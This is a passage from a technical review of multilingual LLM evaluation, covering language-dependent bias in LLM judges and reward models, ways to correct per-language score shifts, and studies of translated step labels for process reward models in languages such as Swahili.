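$\bar{P}$ is the share of language pairs that have the same verdict on an item, averaged over all items, and $p$ is the share of all verdicts that are "correct". $P_e$ is the agreement that would result if the judge gave verdicts at random in those proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is equal to $P_e$.

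The difficulty is that Fu and Liu used the reference answers from each dataset, so every answer the judges saw was right. A good judge should then say "correct" almost every time, and random verdicts in those proportions would agree almost every time too. On the reading questions, the judge Aya Expanse had an accuracy of 96.86% and a kappa of 0.30. Since all the answers were right, $p$ equals the accuracy:

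$$P_e = 0.9686^2 + 0.0314^2 \approx 0.939$$

$$\bar{P} = 0.939 + 0.30 \times (1 - 0.939) \approx 0.957$$

Any two languages therefore had the same verdict about 96% of the time. The same calculation for other judges shows how badly kappa tracks agreement here:

| Judge and task | Accuracy | Kappa | Agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96.1% |
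| Aya Expanse, reading questions | 96.9% | 0.30 | 95.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, translation | 92.4% | 0.08 | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79.3% |
| Aya Expanse, maths | 56.3% | 0.19 | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 57.5% |

GPT-4o's kappa of 0.54 is the highest in the study, yet its verdicts on summaries changed with the language far more often than Aya's on reading questions. Some judges were inconsistent. Aya changed its verdict on a correct maths answer in 40% of language pairs, which is a serious fault. But a reader could not tell this fault apart from GPT-3.5's nearly uniform verdicts on reading questions from the kappa of 0.19 alone. A judge with no errors would have $P_e = 1$, which makes kappa undefined.

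Testing only correct answers also hides excessive leniency, since a judge that approved everything would score 100%. The obvious improvement is to include wrong answers. In a follow-up, *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) paired each question with a right or a wrong answer with equal probability. It reports that GPT-4.1 judged a story-completion task with 94.6% accuracy but a kappa of only 0.29.

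These two numbers cannot both come from the same balanced set of items. With an average error rate of 5.4%, verdicts in two languages can differ on at most 10.8% of items on average, so they agree on at least 89.2%. About half of the verdicts should be "correct", which makes $P_e$ about 0.5 and kappa at least 0.78. The researchers may have sampled separately in each language whether the judge saw a right or wrong answer, in which case the judge was right to change its verdict. Until someone explains the mismatch, the low kappas are not good evidence that recent judges are inconsistent.

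### The prompt changes the scale too

An LLM judge's score also depends on its instructions. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (October 2026), Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro compared nine ways of prompting four open judges in 27 languages, most of them African. They collected over a million scores, largely for human-written reference answers. They too call near-zero kappa on such data an artefact of the skewed scores.

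The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the choice of prompt explained 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from prompts affecting judges differently. Translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Aya's scores for Yoruba fell by 2.16 points on a five-point scale. Part of Gemma's rise occurred because its scores with the plain English prompt were unusually low. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts.

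Zhou and colleagues also translated the rubric into each language, so some of the half-point shift they found for LLM judges may be due to the rubric. The reward models had no rubric, so their shift needs another explanation. In the October study, which languages scored higher also varied with the prompt. The English average ranged from 0.13 points below the low-resource average to 0.21 above it. This comparison is weak, however, because the test items often differed between languages.

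Scores can be stable across languages without being accurate. Asking the judge to reason step by step gave the most stable scores, but giving it the role of an expert evaluator gave the highest correlation with human ratings. On translations into African languages, the only non-English material with human ratings, translated instructions gave Gemma its best correlation (0.46) and Aya its worst (0.22).

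Researchers often use LLM judges in languages where they haven't compared them with human ratings. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* reviewed 33 papers that used these judges outside English or in several languages. In 23, the researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. In eight they didn't check the judge, and in the other two they checked only whether it was consistent. One team built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, which can't show whether its scores shift in the other four.

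The review also cites a study by Hada and colleagues that did compare GPT-4 with human raters in nine languages. GPT-4 tended to give higher scores where the raters disagreed with one another, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. This result supports the direction of the shift that Zhou and colleagues found, and it doesn't depend on M-RewardBench's translations.

### Correcting the scale

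The simplest correction is to estimate each language's shift and subtract it. Let $s_\ell(x, y)$ be the score of response $y$ to question $x$ in language $\ell$. If $\mu_\ell$ is the average of these scores over the parallel items and $\mu$ is the average over all languages, then

$$\hat b_\ell = \mu_\ell - \mu, \qquad s'_\ell(x, y) = s_\ell(x, y) - \hat b_\ell$$

This is equivalent to keeping the raw scores and replacing the common threshold $\tau$ with $\tau + \hat b_\ell$ in each language. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it reduced the average acceptance gap from 33.4 to 11.6 points. They appear to have estimated and tested the shifts on the same scores, so the improvement on new items would probably be smaller.

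The remaining gap has at least two causes. First, scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, with a standard deviation of 5.9 in English and 4.7 in Persian, so equal averages do not give equal acceptance rates. Dividing by the standard deviation as well can correct this, as *XQ-MEval* does for translation scores. Second, about 19% of the remaining variation came from individual items that a scorer treated differently in different languages, which no adjustment to the whole scale can fix.

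The averages have to come from parallel items. Answers in everyday Swahili traffic may really be worse, and a correction based on that traffic would hide the difference. Any method with a separate threshold for each language has to identify the language first, and detection can fail on text that mixes languages.

Developers can apply the same idea to rewards during training. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) adjusted rewards based on similarity in meaning, matching either their averages or their whole distributions across languages. Both methods improved on the baselines, and matching averages alone worked well.

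Combining several judges is less promising, because averaging does not remove a bias they share. In Zhou and colleagues' test, nearly every evaluator favored Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic. Fu and Liu took the majority vote of three open judges. The vote's kappa was higher than that of the least consistent judge in eight of ten comparisons, but higher than that of the most consistent judge in only two. Fu and Lu instead had a small model judge each item in several languages and took the majority verdict. Accuracy on one commonsense test fell from 67.0% to 50.4%, which is no better than guessing. That result means little, though, if the answers did differ between languages.

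Mahmood and colleagues propose a correction that needs no human labels. Let $\bar S_{\ell b}$ be the average score that judge $b$ gives in language $\ell$, and let a dot mark an average over all judges or languages. The correction subtracts

$$(\bar S_{\ell b} - \bar S_{\ell \cdot}) - (\bar S_{\cdot b} - \bar S_{\cdot\cdot})$$

from that judge's scores in that language. This removes the ways in which a judge's scale moves differently from the others'. On the tasks used to estimate the correction, it makes the order of the judges identical in every language by simple algebra. The order also stayed similar on other tasks, with the average rank correlation between languages rising from 0.65 to 0.90. If every judge scores Hindi half a point too high, however, the half point stays.

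The paper also reports that the correction raised a five-judge panel's agreement with M-RewardBench's preferred responses from 68.7% to 76.6%. This is puzzling because the corrections for each language sum to zero across the judges, so they cannot change the panel's plain average. The gain probably comes from something else in the procedure, such as ties, which count as disagreements.

Best-of-N and GRPO avoid the problem by using relative scores. They compare responses to the same prompt, so a constant shift in a language's scores cancels out as long as the responses are all in that language. But relative scores can't be used to tell whether the best of eight responses is good enough to use. One workaround is to accept a response only if it scores higher than a reference answer of known quality in the same language. This works better for a fixed set of questions than for open conversation,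 where no reference exists.

A filter for open conversation still needs a threshold in each language, and the most direct way to set one is with responses that people have labelled. The operator collects bad responses in the language and picks the threshold that lets through, say, 5% of them. With 200 bad responses, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 8%. This method requires labelling in each language, but it controls the error rate the operator cares about and does not assume that the average response is equally good in all of them.

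## Step-level supervision translated from English

Training a process reward model takes hundreds of thousands of labelled steps, whereas setting a filter threshold for one language takes a few hundred labelled responses. Whoever labels the steps must also understand both the mathematics and the language. Anyone who wants a process reward model for Swahili will therefore probably start from the English labels in PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, and must decide whether to translate them first. Weixuan Wang and colleagues compared using the English labels directly with translating them in February 2025. The conference version of their paper, *Demystifying Multilingual Reasoning in Process Reward Modeling* (2025), draws the same conclusions. Their study is still the most direct test of translated step labels.

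### Three kinds of scorer from the same labels

The researchers combined 404,000 examples from PRM800K with 445,000 from Math-Shepherd, averaging a little over six steps each. PRM800K has only 75,000 solutions, so one solution probably supplied several examples. They machine-translated all the examples into German, Spanish, French, Russian, Swahili and Chinese. Each translated solution has the same number of steps as the original, so each step can keep its English label.

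They translated the labeled steps with NLLB, the weaker of the two translators in the M-RewardBench tests, and they report no check of whether the labels still fit the translated steps. They translated the test questions with Google Translate, which *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) found more stable in low-resource languages.

Every scorer started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a maths model that was already multilingual. Wang and colleagues trained three kinds:

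- An own-language scorer learns from labels in one language and judges answers to questions in that language. There are seven of these.
- The English-only scorer learns from the original labels and judges answers in all 11 MGSM languages.
- The seven-language scorer learns from the English labels and all six translations, and also judges all 11 languages.

Japanese, Thai, Bengali and Telugu are unseen languages because no scorer was trained on step labels in them. If a scorer trained on labels in the language being tested beats the English-only scorer, translating the labels was worthwhile. If the seven-language scorer beats the English-only one, it was worthwhile to add translations to the English labels.

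In the best-of-64 test, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct and a maths version of Llama-3.1-8B each wrote 64 solutions per question. The scorer averaged its step scores for each solution, and a program checked the final answer of the highest-scoring one.

### Competition problems

These are the percentages of MATH500 problems solved, where "own", "English" and "seven" are the three kinds of scorer:

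| Question language | Mistral, own | Mistral, English | Mistral, seven | Llama, own | Llama, English | Llama, seven | DeepSeek, own | DeepSeek, English | DeepSeek, seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.0 | 49.0 | 50.2 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 63.8 |
| German | 44.4 | 45.4 | 45.6 | 46.2 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 58.6 |
| Spanish | 45.8 | 45.0 | 47.4 | 45.8 | 46.6 | 45.8 | 60.4 | 59.8 | 60.2 |
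| French | 45.6 | 46.8 | 45.4 | 44.2 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 59.0 | 61.4 | 60.2 |
| Russian | 46.0 | 46.4 | 45.2 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 46.2 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 61.4 |
| Chinese | 41.8 | 43.8 | 42.8 | 46.2 | 45.2 | 47.2 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| Swahili | 25.0 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 28.4 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 30.6 |
| *Average, seen* | 42.5 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.3 | 43.6 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 54.9 | 55.6 |
| Japanese | – | 43.6 | 43.6 | – | 43.0 | 42.0 | – | 54.4 | 55.8 |
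| Thai | – | 34.6 | 35.2 | – | 37.8 | 38.6 | – | 42.6 | 45.4 |
| Bengali | – | 31.4 | 32.6 | – | 36.0 | 34.6 | – | 38.2 | 38.0 |
| Telugu | – | 22.0 | 21.8 | – | 28.2 | 30.2 | – | 32.4 | 35.6 |
| *Average, unseen* | – | 32.9 | 33.3 | – | 36.3 | 36.4 | – | 41.9 | 43.7 |

English labels did about as well as translated ones. In the six seen languages other than English, the English-only scorer beat the own-language scorers by an average of 0.7 points with Mistral and 0.3 with Llama, and trailed them by 0.1 with DeepSeek.

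Seven-language training added little more. Over all the seen languages it gained 0.0, 1.2 and 0.7 points on the English-only scorer. Part of that gain was in English itself, and without English the differences are −0.2, +1.0 and +0.5. In the unseen languages the gains were 0.4, 0.1 and 1.8 points. (The unseen averages for Mistral in the paper's main table, 39.1 and 39.4, do not match its own columns. A later table in the paper gives the correct 33.3 for the seven-language scorer.)

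These differences are small compared with the sampling error. With 500 problems and 45% solved, the standard error for one language is about 2 points, while a gain of 1.2 points is only six problems. A paired comparison could detect smaller differences, because the scorers chose among solutions to the same problems, but it requires per-problem results and the paper gives only totals. Averaging over languages reduces the error less than it might seem to, because every language uses the same 500 problems.

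Training also adds randomness, and the paper reports no repeat runs. The paper describes the English-only scorer and the own-language scorer for English as the same model, yet they score 62.4% and 63.0% with DeepSeek's English solutions.

The half-point lead of English labels with Mistral and Llama may be too small to need explaining. Wang and colleagues suggest that it arose because these generators had learned mostly from English. Any such effect must be indirect, since the scorer starts from the same Qwen model whichever generator it judges. The two generators may have answered some non-English questions in English, so that the English-only scorer was judging English text, but the paper does not separate its results by the language of the trace.

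The near-tie also depends on the scorer's base model. Qwen had already learned something about all these languages before it was trained on step labels, so it only had to learn from the labels how to recognise a wrong step. A base model trained on little Swahili would also have had to learn the language from the labels, which it could not have done if they were in English.

### Word problems in Swahili

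The picture changes on MGSM. The paper puts these results in an appendix and says that they agree with the main ones, but Swahili is a clear exception. The last three columns average the other five seen languages apart from English:

| Generator | Swahili, own | Swahili, English | Swahili, seven | Other five, own | Other five, English | Other five, seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 36.0% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
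| Llama | 62.4% | 50.4% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 82.4% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek | 32.0% | 18.4% | 30.0% | 87.0% | 87.7% | 87.7% |

In Swahili, the English-only scorer trails the one trained on translated Swahili labels by 8.8, 12.0 and 13.6 points across the three generators, or 22, 30 and 34 questions out of 250. These gaps are 2.1 to 3.5 standard errors, even when the two results for each generator are treated as separate samples. The three comparisons use the same questions and the same two scorers, so they are not independent, but they are much stronger evidence of a difference than anything in the MATH500 table.

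Poor translation cannot easily explain the gap. Translation errors would have damaged the Swahili labels but not the English ones, so fewer errors might have widened the gap. The Swahili scorer also beat the seven-language scorer with all three generators, by 2.0 to 2.8 points, although those smaller differences could be due to chance.

Swahili labels helped on MGSM but not on MATH500. One likely reason is that solutions to competition problems consist largely of formulas, while solutions to word problems depend on sentences about who gave what to whom. Another is that the generators may have written too few correct Swahili solutions to the competition problems for a better scorer to make a difference. Anyone who repeats the experiment should record how often at least one of the 64 solutions was correct in each language, which would help to separate these explanations.

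Swahili also accounts for most of the seven-language scorer's advantage over the English-only one on seen languages. Without Swahili, the seven-language scorer leads on MGSM by an average of 1.7 points with Llama, but trails by 0.5 with Mistral and 0.2 with DeepSeek. Among the unseen languages, the only large gain was in Bengali with Llama, from 39.6% to 48.0%.

Dobler and colleagues found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning with checked answers, where transfer was strong overall but target-language data helped more in Swahili and Telugu. The French and German results are reassuring for someone with an English-trained step judge, while the Swahili result is a reason to train on translated labels even if the translations are mediocre.

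This experiment does not show how useful labels made by Swahili speakers would be, because none of its scorers learned from such labels. Translated labels describe mistakes from English solutions, whereas traces that models write in Swahili often skip a needed fact or fall into a loop. Labels on those traces could be much more useful than the translated ones or barely more useful.

### How many languages, and how much English

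The seven-language scorer may also have had more training data in the main comparison. Wang and colleagues don't say that they kept the total number of training examples fixed there, as they did in a follow-up. In the follow-up, they trained scorers on one to seven languages, dividing the examples equally among the languages, and tested them on Llama's MGSM solutions. Average accuracy over the 11 test languages rose up to five training languages and then stopped rising. The best number of training languages varied by test language.

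The researchers attribute this to each language getting fewer examples as the number of languages grows. That fits the design, but it also means the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of adding a sixth language while keeping all the data for the first five. The last point on the curve is also weaker than the others, since there is only one way to choose seven languages out of seven.

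In a second experiment, they varied the percentage of English examples and divided the rest equally among the other six languages. Going from no English to 1% English noticeably improved the results, most of all in unseen languages. Nearly all of the improvement came before English reached 50% of the data. Accuracy declined slightly after that, but a scorer trained on 70% English still beat one trained on English alone. Developers who translate step labels should therefore keep the English originals in the training data.

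The results did not suggest that a closely related language is the best source of labels. When the researchers tested each own-language scorer on every language, the Russian one did best in French, Swahili, Chinese, Telugu and Thai, none of which is Slavic or uses the Cyrillic alphabet. Russian labels seem unlikely to help a scorer judge French solutions better than French labels do. An unusually good training run or a Russian translation with fewer errors could produce the same result, so this evidence is not a good reason to choose Russian.

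The seven-language scorer's lead over the other two grew as the number of solutions per question rose from 2 to 64. It also stayed ahead of the English-only scorer when the researchers trained both with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. LoRA scorers were less accurate than fully trained ones, especially on MATH500.

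### Scoring steps or whole solutions

Step labels would be easier to justify if step scorers clearly outperformed scorers that need only final answers. Wang and colleagues trained an outcome reward model on the same seven languages, starting from the same Qwen model, and compared it with the seven-language step scorer. They also tried majority voting, which returns the most common answer among the 64 and uses no scorer. These are averages over all 11 languages:

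| Test and generator | Single answer | Majority vote | Outcome scorer | Step scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Mistral | 22.11% | 29.20% | 39.54% | 39.55% |
| MATH500, Llama | 22.07% | 30.60% | 40.49% | 41.71% |
| MATH500, DeepSeek | 26.38% | 44.96% | 50.96% | 51.25% |
| MGSM, Mistral | 49.63% | 56.51% | 64.84% | 65.45% |
| MGSM, Llama | 56.18% | 63.13% | 65.20% | 71.93% |
| MGSM, DeepSeek | 52.95% | 70.76% | 74.44% | 75.42% |

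On MATH500, the step scorer and the outcome scorer both beat a vote by 6 to 11 points. The difference between the two scorers is much smaller, within 1.3 points in five of the six rows and only 0.01 with Mistral on MATH500. The paper concludes that step scoring is better across all languages and generators, but in the unseen languages the outcome scorer was ahead on that same test, with 34.25% against 33.30%.

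The exception is Llama's MGSM solutions, where the step scorer leads by 6.73 points overall and by 10.5 in the unseen languages. The outcome scorer nearly matched the step scorer on the other generators' solutions to the same questions, so something about Llama's solutions hurt its performance, and the paper doesn't identify what.

Averaging the step scores may be one reason for the near-ties. Take an invented case in which a flawed ten-step solution has nine steps that score 0.9 and one wrong step that scores 0.1, while every step of a correct solution scores 0.8. The averages are

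$$\frac{9 \times 0.9 + 0.1}{10} = 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10 \times 0.8}{10} = 0.80$$

so best-of-2 returns the flawed solution, even though the scorer found the mistake. Taking the lowest step score instead would give 0.1 and 0.8 and return the correct one. With long solutions, averaging discards much of what a step judge knows. A tester can recompute the results with the product and the minimum at almost no cost, because the step scores are already there.

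Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the two kinds of scoring in a different way and found whole-solution scoring ahead on average. Their step scorer guided the writing. In each of $S$ rounds, the generator proposed $c$ continuations of 128 tokens and the scorer chose one. The outcome scorer picked the best of $k$ finished solutions. Both scorers had 72 billion parameters, and the researchers matched the estimated cost of the two methods:

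$$C_{\text{outcome}} = k\,(2N_G D + 4N_V), \qquad C_{\text{step}} = Sc\,(2N_G \times 128 + 4N_V)$$

Here $N_G$ and $N_V$ are the numbers of parameters in the generator and the scorer, and $D$ is the average length of a solution, 921 tokens. At the largest budget, $k = 8$ finished solutions take about as much compute as $S = 5$ rounds with $c = 8$ continuations each.

Five rounds of 128 tokens allow 640 tokens, well short of the average solution. If the formula describes the actual runs, the step method had to stop before many solutions were complete. The researchers noticed in early trials that too few rounds kept solutions from finishing. The formula also counts the same compute for scoring one step as for scoring a whole solution, so the budgets are only roughly equal. The result is a fair warning about how much compute step-by-step guidance needs, but weaker evidence about whether step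 scores are accurate.

Son and colleagues found that outcome scoring helped more as $k$ increased on 100 translated MATH problems in 55 languages. On the 30 harder AIME problems, increasing $k$ raised a 1.5-billion-parameter generator's English score from 16.7% to 26.7% and then to 36.7%, but in other languages it made little difference and scores sometimes fell. They suspect that the generator wrote too few good candidates outside English. A larger budget also raised the average accuracy of step-guided writing in 14 languages, but the model did not solve the same problems more consistently across those languages.

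### Step scores as training rewards

Wang and colleagues also used their seven-language step scorer to train a model. They took the Llama generator and applied PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a reward after every step. A second run rewarded only the whole solution, using the outcome scorer. These are the MGSM results when each model writes a single answer:

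| Question language | Before training | Outcome rewards | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.4% | 80.4% | 82.4% |
| German | 68.8% | 64.0% | 68.8% |
| Spanish | 72.0% | 71.2% | 76.0% |
| French | 67.6% | 68.0% | 71.6% |
| Russian | 69.6% | 68.4% | 71.2% |
| Chinese | 59.6% | 64.0% | 62.8% |
| Swahili | 33.6% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| *Average, seen by the scorer* | 64.2% | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| Japanese | 48.8% | 46.8% | 49.2% |
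| Thai | 56.8% | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Bengali | 45.2% | 41.2% | 40.4% |
| Telugu | 17.6% | 20.4% | 18.0% |
| *Average, unseen* | 42.1% | 39.9% | 41.1% |

Step rewards raised the overall average from 56.2% to 58.0%, while outcome rewards lowered it by 0.3 points. The gain came entirely from languages for which the scorer had labels. In the other four languages, the average fell by 1.0 point with step rewards and 2.2 points with outcome rewards. Bengali dropped from 45.2% to 40.4%.

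The two Bengali scores differ by 12 questions out of 250, which could be chance. The overall gain is also uncertain, because Miller's standard error for an average over MGSM's ten translations was 1.62 points. The table does contradict the paper's statement that step rewards "consistently" outperform the alternatives, since outcome rewards did better in Chinese, Bengali and Telugu.

Another limitation is that the training questions came from MetaMathQA, an English collection, so the scorer probably judged mostly English text during training. If so, its mistakes in Bengali would have had little effect on the model, and the drop would have come from how the English training carried over. No run used the English-only scorer, so the table can't show whether its rewards would have worked as well.

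The same Llama model reached 71.9% on MGSM when the step scorer picked the best of 64 solutions. This is a far larger improvement than training achieved, but it requires generating 64 solutions each time the model answers a question.

### Can the scorer find the wrong step?

In every result so far, a program checked a final answer, so none shows whether a scorer can tell which step is wrong. Wang and colleagues ran a narrower experiment than their abstract suggests. They write there that multilingual scorers "reduce early-stage reasoning errors", which seems to address this question.

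The researchers took solutions from a Russian translation of PRM800K's test set and kept those on which all three scorers got the final answer wrong. They then found the first step each scorer misjudged and classed it as early (steps 1 to 5), middle (6 to 10) or late (11 to 15). The seven-language scorer made a smaller share of its first mistakes in the early steps.

The evidence comes from one language and concerns the scorer's own errors, not errors in a model's reasoning. The figures are shares of each scorer's first mistakes, so a smaller share of early mistakes means a larger share of late ones and doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes in total. They include only cases that all three scorers got wrong, so they don't show how often each one fails. The test set averages 22 steps per solution, so many solutions continue past the last group of steps.

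Wang and colleagues could have run a better test, because they had human step labels from PRM800K and a way to translate them. They could have reported, for each language, how often a scorer finds the first wrong step and how often it accepts a correct solution. *ProcessBench* combines these two rates into an $F_1$ score, using 3,400 English test cases in which human experts marked the error locations. In other languages, bilingual annotators would first have to recheck the labels, because a translator can correct a wrong step. Until someone reports such figures, Wang and colleagues' results support using an English-trained step judge to choose among solutions in high-resource languages, but not to tell a student or a model where the mistake is.

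### Later work

Research since then has mostly moved away from translated step labels. In *Best-of-L*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2026) cite Wang and colleagues but trained an outcome scorer. They translated the GSM8K training questions into eight languages, had three models answer them, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. The resulting 88,000 examples include equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions in each language.

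Their new idea is to have the generator answer each question once in each of eight languages and let the scorer pick the best solution. With Qwen2.5-7B, this solved 92.4% of MGSM questions, compared with an average of 81.3% across languages when all eight solutions were in the same language. A single English answer was right 85.2% of the time.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, they report how often at least one of the candidates was correct, so it is possible to calculate how much of the available improvement the scorer captured:

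$$G = \frac{A_{\text{chosen}} - A_{\text{single}}}{A_{\text{any}} - A_{\text{single}}}$$

$A_{\text{chosen}}$ is the accuracy after selection, $A_{\text{single}}$ is the average accuracy of a single answer, and $A_{\text{any}}$ is the share of questions with at least one correct candidate. Within one language, $G$ is $(81.3 - 72.2)/(87.2 - 72.2) \approx 0.61$. Across languages, it is $(92.4 - 72.2)/(96.4 - 72.2) \approx 0.83$. Part of the 0.83 comes from English, since always choosing the English answer would already give 0.54.

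A uniform bonus for one language would do the most damage in this use, but the scorer still worked. However, it was trained on correct and incorrect solutions in all eight languages, which tie its scores to an absolute scale in each. A scorer trained only on English would lack that scale in other languages, and Rajaee and colleagues did not test one. Their method also improves results for English only when the number of samples is small. With more samples, sampling repeatedly in English and choosing the best solution was more accurate. A user who can translate a Swahili question into English may therefore do better with several English solutions than with one in each of eight languages.

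They left out own-language scorers because Wang and colleagues had found them consistently worse than multilingual ones. On Swahili MGSM, however, own-language scorers did better with every generator, so the omission matters for low-resource languages.

*Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) uses English supervision without translating any labels. Two copies of the same model serve as student and teacher. The student attempts a problem in a low-resource language. The teacher also sees the English question and a reference solution, and it supplies a training signal for each token of the student's attempt. In 17 African languages, the method outperformed the untrained Qwen3 models and GRPO with rewards for whole answers. The signal is finer than a step label and applies to text the student wrote in the target language. However, the method requires the model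 to connect an English solution with, say, a Yoruba one, and it improves the solver without producing a scorer that can be tested separately.

Other methods compare the steps with a reference. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) pairs the steps of a model's trace with those of a known correct trace and rewards their average similarity, along with the similarity of the whole trace and the use of the right language. *IRIS* (2026) also includes agreement with reference steps in its reward, and releases 29,000 problems with step-level annotations in English, Hindi and Marathi. It reports substantial gains in low-resource settings and modest ones in high-resource languages. The weakness of these rewards is that a valid solution by another route may resemble the reference very little, while a wrong step such as "36 − 8 = 24" differs from the correct one by a single digit.

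*TAPO* (2026) divides a response into two parts, translating the question and solving it, and rewards each separately. The translation reward targets misread questions, which cause many of the failures when models reason in English about Swahili problems. The solution reward still depends only on the final answer, while the translation reward comes from XCOMET, a quality-estimation model. This makes the translation reward least reliable in the languages where it is most needed, as the paper notes that XCOMET performs poorly on Telugu and Swahili and that models can learn to exploit it.

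*AdaMame* uses training traces that GPT-5 nano wrote directly in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, rather than translated ones, so that models could learn how reasoning proceeds in each language. The researchers kept the traces that were in the right language, followed the format and ended in the correct answer, about 72% of the total. Nobody labelled the steps, so a trace with a wrong step could still pass if its final answer was correct.

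Two projects cover more languages but do not judge the steps of a solution. The *mR3* judges, which cover 72 languages, score whole responses. *Verifying the Subjective* divides the judge's evaluation into a checklist of reasoning steps and task criteria, and reports substantial improvements on seven kinds of subjective task in 50 low-resource languages. Such a checklist could in principle include whether each step of a proof follows from the last, but subjective tasks have no answer key to check the result against.

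## Whether English standards for a good reasoning step hold elsewhere

A reward model trained on step labels for English solutions learns a standard for what makes a good step, and it applies the same standard to Telugu traces. That standard could fail in Telugu in two ways. Reasoning habits that accompany right answers in English might accompany wrong ones in Telugu. Or correct Telugu solutions might include steps that English solutions don't, and the model would score those steps too low.

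### Sixteen features of a trace

Ki and colleagues tested the first possibility in April 2026. Four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered 250 MGSM-Rev2 problems and 60 AIME problems in ten languages, three times each. The researchers then measured 16 features of the traces:

- Three features involve a comparison with English. They are the COMET-QE score of the translated question, and how similar the trace is to the model's English trace for the same problem, first in meaning and then in structure.
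- Five describe the steps. They are the number of steps, their validity (how far each one follows from the steps it depends on), their direct utility (the share that lead to the final answer), their indirect utility (the share that support those), and how much the trace raises the model's own probability of the right answer.
- Eight give the share of steps of one kind, such as planning, calculating, self-checking, pulling results together or expressing uncertainty.

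GPT-4o labeled each step's type and the earlier steps it depended on. In the four-step pencil solution, every step leads to the answer, so its direct utility is 1. If a fifth step worked out how many pencils four boxes would hold, the direct utility would fall to 0.8, because the answer doesn't depend on that step.

For each feature, model and language, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

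$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z)$$

Here $z$ is how many standard deviations the trace lies above the average for its language, and $\sigma$ is the same squashing function as in the Bradley-Terry model. They summarise each feature by the difference in predicted accuracy between a trace one standard deviation above the average and a trace one below it:

$$\Delta\text{Acc} = \sigma(\alpha + \beta) - \sigma(\alpha - \beta)$$

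As an invented example, self-checking might have $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ in English. A trace with a lot of self-checking would then be right 82% of the time and a trace with little would be right 62% of the time, so $\Delta\text{Acc}$ would be +20 points. If $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = -0.4$ in Swahili, the same accuracies would be 40% and 60%, and $\Delta\text{Acc}$ would be −20 points. A reward for self-checking would therefore favour the better traces in English and the worse ones in Swahili.

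### Where the features agree and where they reverse

Most of the features correlated with correctness in the same direction in English and in the other languages. Useful steps, calculation and combining results were associated with right answers, and expressions of uncertainty were mostly associated with wrong ones. The number of steps made almost no difference. This is mildly encouraging for using an English-trained step judge in other languages, because it suggests that much of what the judge has learned still applies.

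The exceptions appear in individual languages, where some features that go with correct answers in English go with wrong ones. On MGSM-Rev2, self-checking went with higher accuracy in English but lower accuracy in Swahili and Telugu. On AIME, the estimated effect of validity was close to the maximum of 100 points in English but negative in some other languages. Stating the final answer more often also helped in English but sometimes went with wrong answers in other languages.

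A plausible explanation for the self-checking result is that a model that half understands a question has more reason to keep checking. The checking may then be a symptom of the trouble rather than its cause, and Swahili need not require a different kind of reasoning. In one problem, Billy has eight customers for his DVDs. Three buy one each, two buy two each and three buy none. The English trace checks that the groups add up to eight and moves on to the correct answer, 7. The Swahili trace keeps going back to points it had already settled and ends with 10. One of the Qwen3 models solved 98.8% of the problems in English, with 26 steps on average. In Swahili it solved 37.2% with 41 steps, and 39% of those steps expressed uncertainty. Kang and colleagues' finding that a trusted English translation closed most of the Swahili gap on easy questions fits this explanation. If this explanation is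 right, a reward that penalised self-checking in Swahili would reduce the checking without correcting the misreading.

Checking is not always associated with wrong answers in languages other than English. In a second analysis, Ki and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that pick out recurring patterns in text, to find patterns that separate right traces from wrong ones. Chinese AIME traces in which the model checked earlier calculations by logical deduction were right 38 percentage points more often than those without such checks. Spanish AIME traces with repeated uses of "Wait" were right 17 points less often than those without them.

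There is more reason to doubt the reversal of validity. A classifier compares each step separately with the earlier steps it depends on, and the score is the share of those earlier steps that imply it. But many steps follow only from two facts together. For example, "28 ÷ 4 = 7 pencils each" requires both the 28 pencils and the 4 children. This may be why average validity on AIME was often only about 0.02. The classifier was also trained on English sentence pairs, so it could misclassify sound steps in Telugu.

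English traces on MGSM-Rev2 showed almost no effect for any feature. Ki and colleagues suggest that the models often solve these easy problems internally and use the trace mainly to report the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) gives this some support by finding that accuracy depends more on what the trace has already spelled out on AIME than on MGSM. Another possible explanation for the Qwen3 models is that they get over 98% of these problems right in English, which leaves very few wrong traces to predict.

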